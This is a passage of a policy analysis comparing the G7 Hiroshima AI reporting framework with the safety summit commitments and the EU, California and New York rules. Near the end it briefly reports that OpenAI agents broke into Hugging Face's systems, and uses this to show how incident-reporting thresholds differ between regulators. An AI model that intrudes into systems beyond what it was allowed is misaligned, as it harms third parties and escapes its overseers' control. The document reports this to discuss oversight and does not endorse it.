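In 2024 the case for keeping both forums was fairly simple. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* argued that the Hiroshima process could add to efforts such as Bletchley because the G7 was well suited to making shared rules. Most of the global companies developing advanced AI were based in G7 countries, so compatible rules there would spare them the cost of complying several times over. As democracies, G7 members could agree on human rights and the rule of law as well as safety, which is harder in a larger group. National laws could then refer to the Code or copy parts of it. Japan had already written the Guiding Principles into its guidelines for business.

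On this account, the G7 would write the rules, while the summits would supply the evidence and bring in countries outside the G7's group of democracies. Many participants at Bletchley thought that frontier risks required governments to look "beyond traditional groupings" and work with countries whose interests differed from their own. The summits included China, and some Chinese developers, whom a rule for G7 companies would not have reached, later signed the Commitments. The summits also produced a shared scientific report and the network of testing institutes.

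There are good reasons to doubt that this division ever worked well. The joint testing plan from Bletchley involved only the G7 members and a few close partners, so it never depended on the summit's wider membership. The G7 also did only part of its own job. CSIS thought the Code was too vague to give developers useful guidance and called for a "2.0" version with common definitions, standard formats for transparency reports and clearer rules on sharing incidents. Two years later, the ministers had revised the questionnaire about the Code but had not produced a new version of the Code.

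By 2026 each forum had also taken up the other's topics. The G7 ministers were discussing loss of control and precautions before release, which had been Britain's topics at Bletchley. The New Delhi summit dealt with skills, growth and energy efficiency, as did much of the G7's declaration in May, which includes a tool to help small firms prepare for AI and passages on electricity supply and cancer detection. The forums now overlap at least as much on the adoption of AI as on its dangers, and a division between rules and science does little to explain why two sets of officials should work on both adoption and dangers.

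Defenders of having several forums can reply that when one stalls, another may keep going. At the 2025 Paris summit, US Vice-President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, and the United States refused to sign the statement. Fifteen months later, the country was among the G7 members behind a declaration that commended the Reporting Framework and brought in the International Network. The G7 also returned to severe risks after the Paris and New Delhi summits had largely dropped them. With a single forum, a reluctant host or a refusal to sign could have stopped the work for a year or more.

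This is a fair argument for having more than one forum, but it does not settle who should finish work that another forum has started. The clearest example is the shared risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul and the Paris summit failed to deliver. The G7's declaration of May 2026 does not mention them, and the Paris Call promises a common framework without stating that it will include any. In each new text, governments refer to the earlier ones, which is easy, but leave the hard part undone. Having several forums does more harm through this kind of neglect than through repeated meetings.

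Merging the two tracks would be difficult, partly because governments have an interest in the forums they founded. 春夏冬 pointed out that Japan gains when the G7 uses existing work, because it can bring in the Hiroshima framework, whereas with a new institution governments would again compete over design and leadership. Britain and France could make a similar argument about the summits they hosted. A more realistic step would be to give one body a specific task and have the other forums adopt the result. For example, the International Network could be asked to draft common tests for biological risk.

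The Paris Call's common framework could become such a task, but neither of the 2027 hosts was on the list of signatories on 10 November. The United States takes over the G7 presidency that year, and Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in June.

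## What companies have published under each track

The OECD officially launched the Hiroshima Reporting Framework at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Companies answer a standard questionnaire for their Hiroshima reports but choose the format of their own safety frameworks.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

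The Code of Conduct has no signatories, so at first outsiders had no easy way to tell which developers were following it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 ministers' working group turned to the OECD to provide the monitoring the ministers had promised. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). By the end of the year, G7 members had agreed on the questions and the basic procedure. Reporting opened on 7 February 2025, according to a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026).

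The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered how an organisation finds and assesses risks, manages them and secures its systems, reports publicly on its models, governs itself and handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, invests in safety research, and works on global problems. Most sections correspond to several of the Code's eleven actions. The risk management section, for example, includes privacy and copyright.

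To take part in the Hiroshima AI reporting framework, an organisation has to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They can privately ask for more information, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. Participating organisations appear on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process). The brand is not an endorsement of their practices or a certification that they follow the Code.

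The OECD can remove an organisation that lets its report lapse, knowingly gives inaccurate information or acts against what it reported. The OECD does not investigate, so it depends on someone else discovering the problem.

### Who has reported

Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round, published in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The total had reached 25 by the end of the year. The OECD then revised the questionnaire, and 31 organisations reported under version 2.0 between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Their reports came out together on 2 October, and four more followed in November.

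Although the total rose only from 25 to 31, 15 of the 31 organisations in the OECD's table of reports were new, and the other 16 had also reported in 2025. Nine of the original 25 had not filed again by late November, including the Israeli developer AI21 as well as Amazon and SoftBank, which had both pledged in May to do so. The Japanese guide counts 57 organisations that made this pledge, most of which the OECD (2026) named when it launched the new version. Fewer than half had a new report in the table six months later.

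Nine of the 15 organisations that reported for the first time in October were French, although no French organisation had reported the year before. They include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so its encouragement probably helped. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, similarly accounted for nine of the first 25 organisations to report. The table lists no organisations from Britain or Italy in either year, although Italy's presidency oversaw the framework's design.

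These totals are weak evidence about frontier AI, because the framework is also open to organisations that only use advanced AI. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea took part in both years. Only five of the 35 reports from 2026 came from companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and, it appears, Google.

### The two lists compared

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted published safety frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Four signatories had joined only days before the deadline, but two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were among the twelve. Joining late could therefore explain at most two of the eight missing frameworks.

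The table sorts the twenty signatories by whether they had a safety framework at that point and whether they have filed a Hiroshima report in either year.

| | Hiroshima report | No Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework by December 2025** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| **No safety framework by then** | None | 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

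All six signatories that submitted Hiroshima reports to the OECD had also published a safety framework, so none used the report as a substitute. The companies that missed the Seoul deadline by the widest margin did not take part in the Hiroshima process either. Both tracks thus obtained documents from the same fairly cooperative companies, and the second reporting scheme did little to reach the others.

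Some of the absent companies were ineligible to report. A reporting organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD), or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China does not qualify, which rules out 01.ai, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The United Arab Emirates, home of G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, did not qualify either when *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules. The paper counted 13 countries in the Friends Group whose governments supported the process but whose organisations could not report, and it recommended admitting all of them.

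The other nine absentees could have reported. Meta and xAI are the most important, since both develop frontier models. Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 to file a report but was not in the table by late November. In 2023, Inflection AI declared its support for all eleven of the Code's actions, but it has never filed a report. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, appear on neither list.

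Conversely, the Hiroshima process has reached some developers that the Seoul summit did not. NTT, Preferred Networks and AI21 all build language models, but none signed the Commitments. Their models are less capable than the leading ones, so little in a Seoul-style framework might apply to them. They still handle personal data and generate text that people may mistake for human writing, and the Code covers both.

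### How informative the reports are

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a working paper published in September 2025, compares what organisations wrote about each of the seven subjects in the first 20 reports. Larger technology companies tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only some of the larger ones were trying out watermarks and similar tools. According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies that sell to the public often published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information through contracts.

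This is a useful survey of what organisations say they do, but the OECD relied on their own accounts, so it cannot establish whether they do it or whether it works. The summary calls the Reporting Framework "a quiet but significant revolution" in AI governance, which seems too strong because the first round produced only 20 unverified questionnaires.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical in their study, a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States. They read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with material on particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users, while the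 rest took a mixed or different approach. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that their reports covered different things.

The answers were also hard to verify. Many organisations did not distinguish between what they had done and what they were planning. They described red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well their safeguards worked. This was partly because many questions in the questionnaire asked whether an organisation did something, so it could reply that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data.

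Larger companies did not always give more detail. Some developers of large models described their procedures at length but stayed vague about what they did in practice, and others gave short answers with links to documents on their own websites. Bogen and colleagues concluded that companies under intense public scrutiny may disclose less in the report itself, although they have the staff to disclose more. Smaller organisations had fewer documents to link to and tended to answer directly.

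The researchers recruited the study's survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the finding that about half knew of the framework, but not in detail, applies only to people already interested in AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. These ties may be a reason to discount the study's praise for the framework, but they give less reason to doubt its criticisms, several of which apply to large technology companies.

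Version 2.0 deals with part of the problem. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each carries it out. The questionnaire also distinguishes between model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, and covers AI agents, which act with some independence on a user's behalf. The OECD (2026) presented the revision as a way to bring in small and medium-sized firms, and the G7 ministers commended it the next day.

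The OECD's simplified questionnaire does not make the answers any easier to verify. Bogen and colleagues had wanted organisations to state which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who did the audit and what it found. They had also suggested a separate, lighter questionnaire for small organisations, so that the main one could stay demanding. The OECD simplified the main one instead, which helps small firms, but readers learn little from a box ticked by Anthropic or OpenAI without an explanation beside it.

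Participants have resisted ranking the reports as a way to improve them. They told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. Their concern about honesty is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. But if readers cannot tell a good report from a poor one, a company with strong safeguards gains little from describing them carefully.

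Safety frameworks are harder to compare with one another than Hiroshima reports because they follow no common questionnaire. But they make it easier to hold a company to account, since in a good framework the company commits to specific steps if a model has certain capabilities, and readers can later check whether it took them. Hiroshima reports mostly describe current practices, so they contain fewer commitments a company could break.

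### One risk in two documents

Safety frameworks and Hiroshima reports differ most clearly in how they treat a single danger, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A safety framework should set out in advance the company's limit for that danger and what the company will do if a model reaches it. A Hiroshima report covers the same danger in its sections on assessing and managing risk, alongside privacy, discrimination and ordinary security.

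Companies that have both a Hiroshima Process report and a safety framework can reuse much of the same material. The OECD found that organisations building highly capable models reported using capability thresholds to trigger extra safeguards, which is the central idea of a safety framework. Bogen and colleagues found that some developers relied heavily on their existing safety policies and on system cards, which describe how a company tested a particular model.

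A company's Hiroshima report probably adds little about biological weapons for a reader who already has the company's safety framework and system cards. It adds more about how the company trains its staff, responds to incidents, protects personal data and labels its models' output. For a company without a safety framework, the report may be the only organised account of how it handles risk.

Linking saves work, but if a company rewrites the linked page, its report no longer shows what the company was doing in the reporting year. Bogen and colleagues therefore advised organisations to answer within the questionnaire, even if this meant copying text from elsewhere. Some repetition would improve the reports by letting readers compare one year with the next.

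### Is the reporting duplicated?

The complaint about duplication has some support. Bogen and colleagues listed duplication and cost among the concerns the OECD needs to address, and participants in the first round asked for closer alignment with other national and international schemes. Duplication burdens small firms most, because they may have no staff assigned to fill in such forms.

Only six signatories have published both a Hiroshima report and a Seoul safety framework. Most are large companies with legal and policy staff, and they can meet much of the second request with documents they prepared for the first. The small firms that struggle with the Hiroshima questionnaire have generally not signed the Seoul Commitments.

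Several participants see the questionnaire as a way to reduce duplicate reporting. In the OECD (2025) announcement of the first analysis, Microsoft suggested that a common framework could streamline reporting. Salesforce made a similar argument in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Others said the exercise had the unexpected benefit of bringing their technical, legal and executive teams together. These organisations all chose to take part, and Meta and xAI, which did not, may view the burden of reporting differently.

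Defenders of separate documents can also argue that the documents serve different readers. Researchers and governments need a safety framework to see where a company would draw the line on severe risks. A business choosing an AI supplier may care more about security, privacy and how the supplier handles complaints, which a Hiroshima report can cover in one place. This division is reasonable, but it justifies two documents only if both groups read them, which so far is partly hypothetical. Bogen and colleagues found that the intended audience for the Hiroshima reports was unclear and that many organisations deploying AI did not know about them or think them relevant.

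### Where the law now asks for the same information

Binding rules have begun to cover many of the same subjects. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice or by other means.

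The EU code's safety and security chapter draws a good deal on the kind of policy that companies first wrote voluntarily. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a late draft of the chapter, measure by measure, with what leading companies had already promised or done. Some US states are also making it a legal requirement to publish safety frameworks, which companies did voluntarily under the summit commitments. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish these frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027.

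A company can reuse evidence across these regimes more easily than it can reuse a finished report. In June 2026, CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU code. *Bridging frameworks*, which two CeSIA writers contributed to the OECD's website, reports that 80% of the questions touched on EU requirements and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, had strong or partial alignment. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse it to answer a large part of the questionnaire.

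Filing a Hiroshima report does not satisfy the AI Act, and the OECD warns participants that it is not equivalent to compliance with any other scheme. Hiroshima reports are public in full, whereas a regulator can ask for confidential details that a company would be unwise to publish, such as how someone got around its safeguards.

One incident shows why a single form would be difficult to write. When OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recounts that California officials said the same incident fell below their law's threshold for reporting. GovAI also pointed out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. An annual questionnaire could record how the company responded, but it would be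 far too slow to warn anyone.

Governments could still agree on common definitions and let companies attach the same evidence to different forms. The Paris Call's promise of a standard format for publishing findings is a step toward this. So is the Friends Group's 2026 action plan, under which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Singapore's media regulator and Fayston Preparatory School are to study how the Reporting Framework fits with national schemes, according to the ministry's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*.
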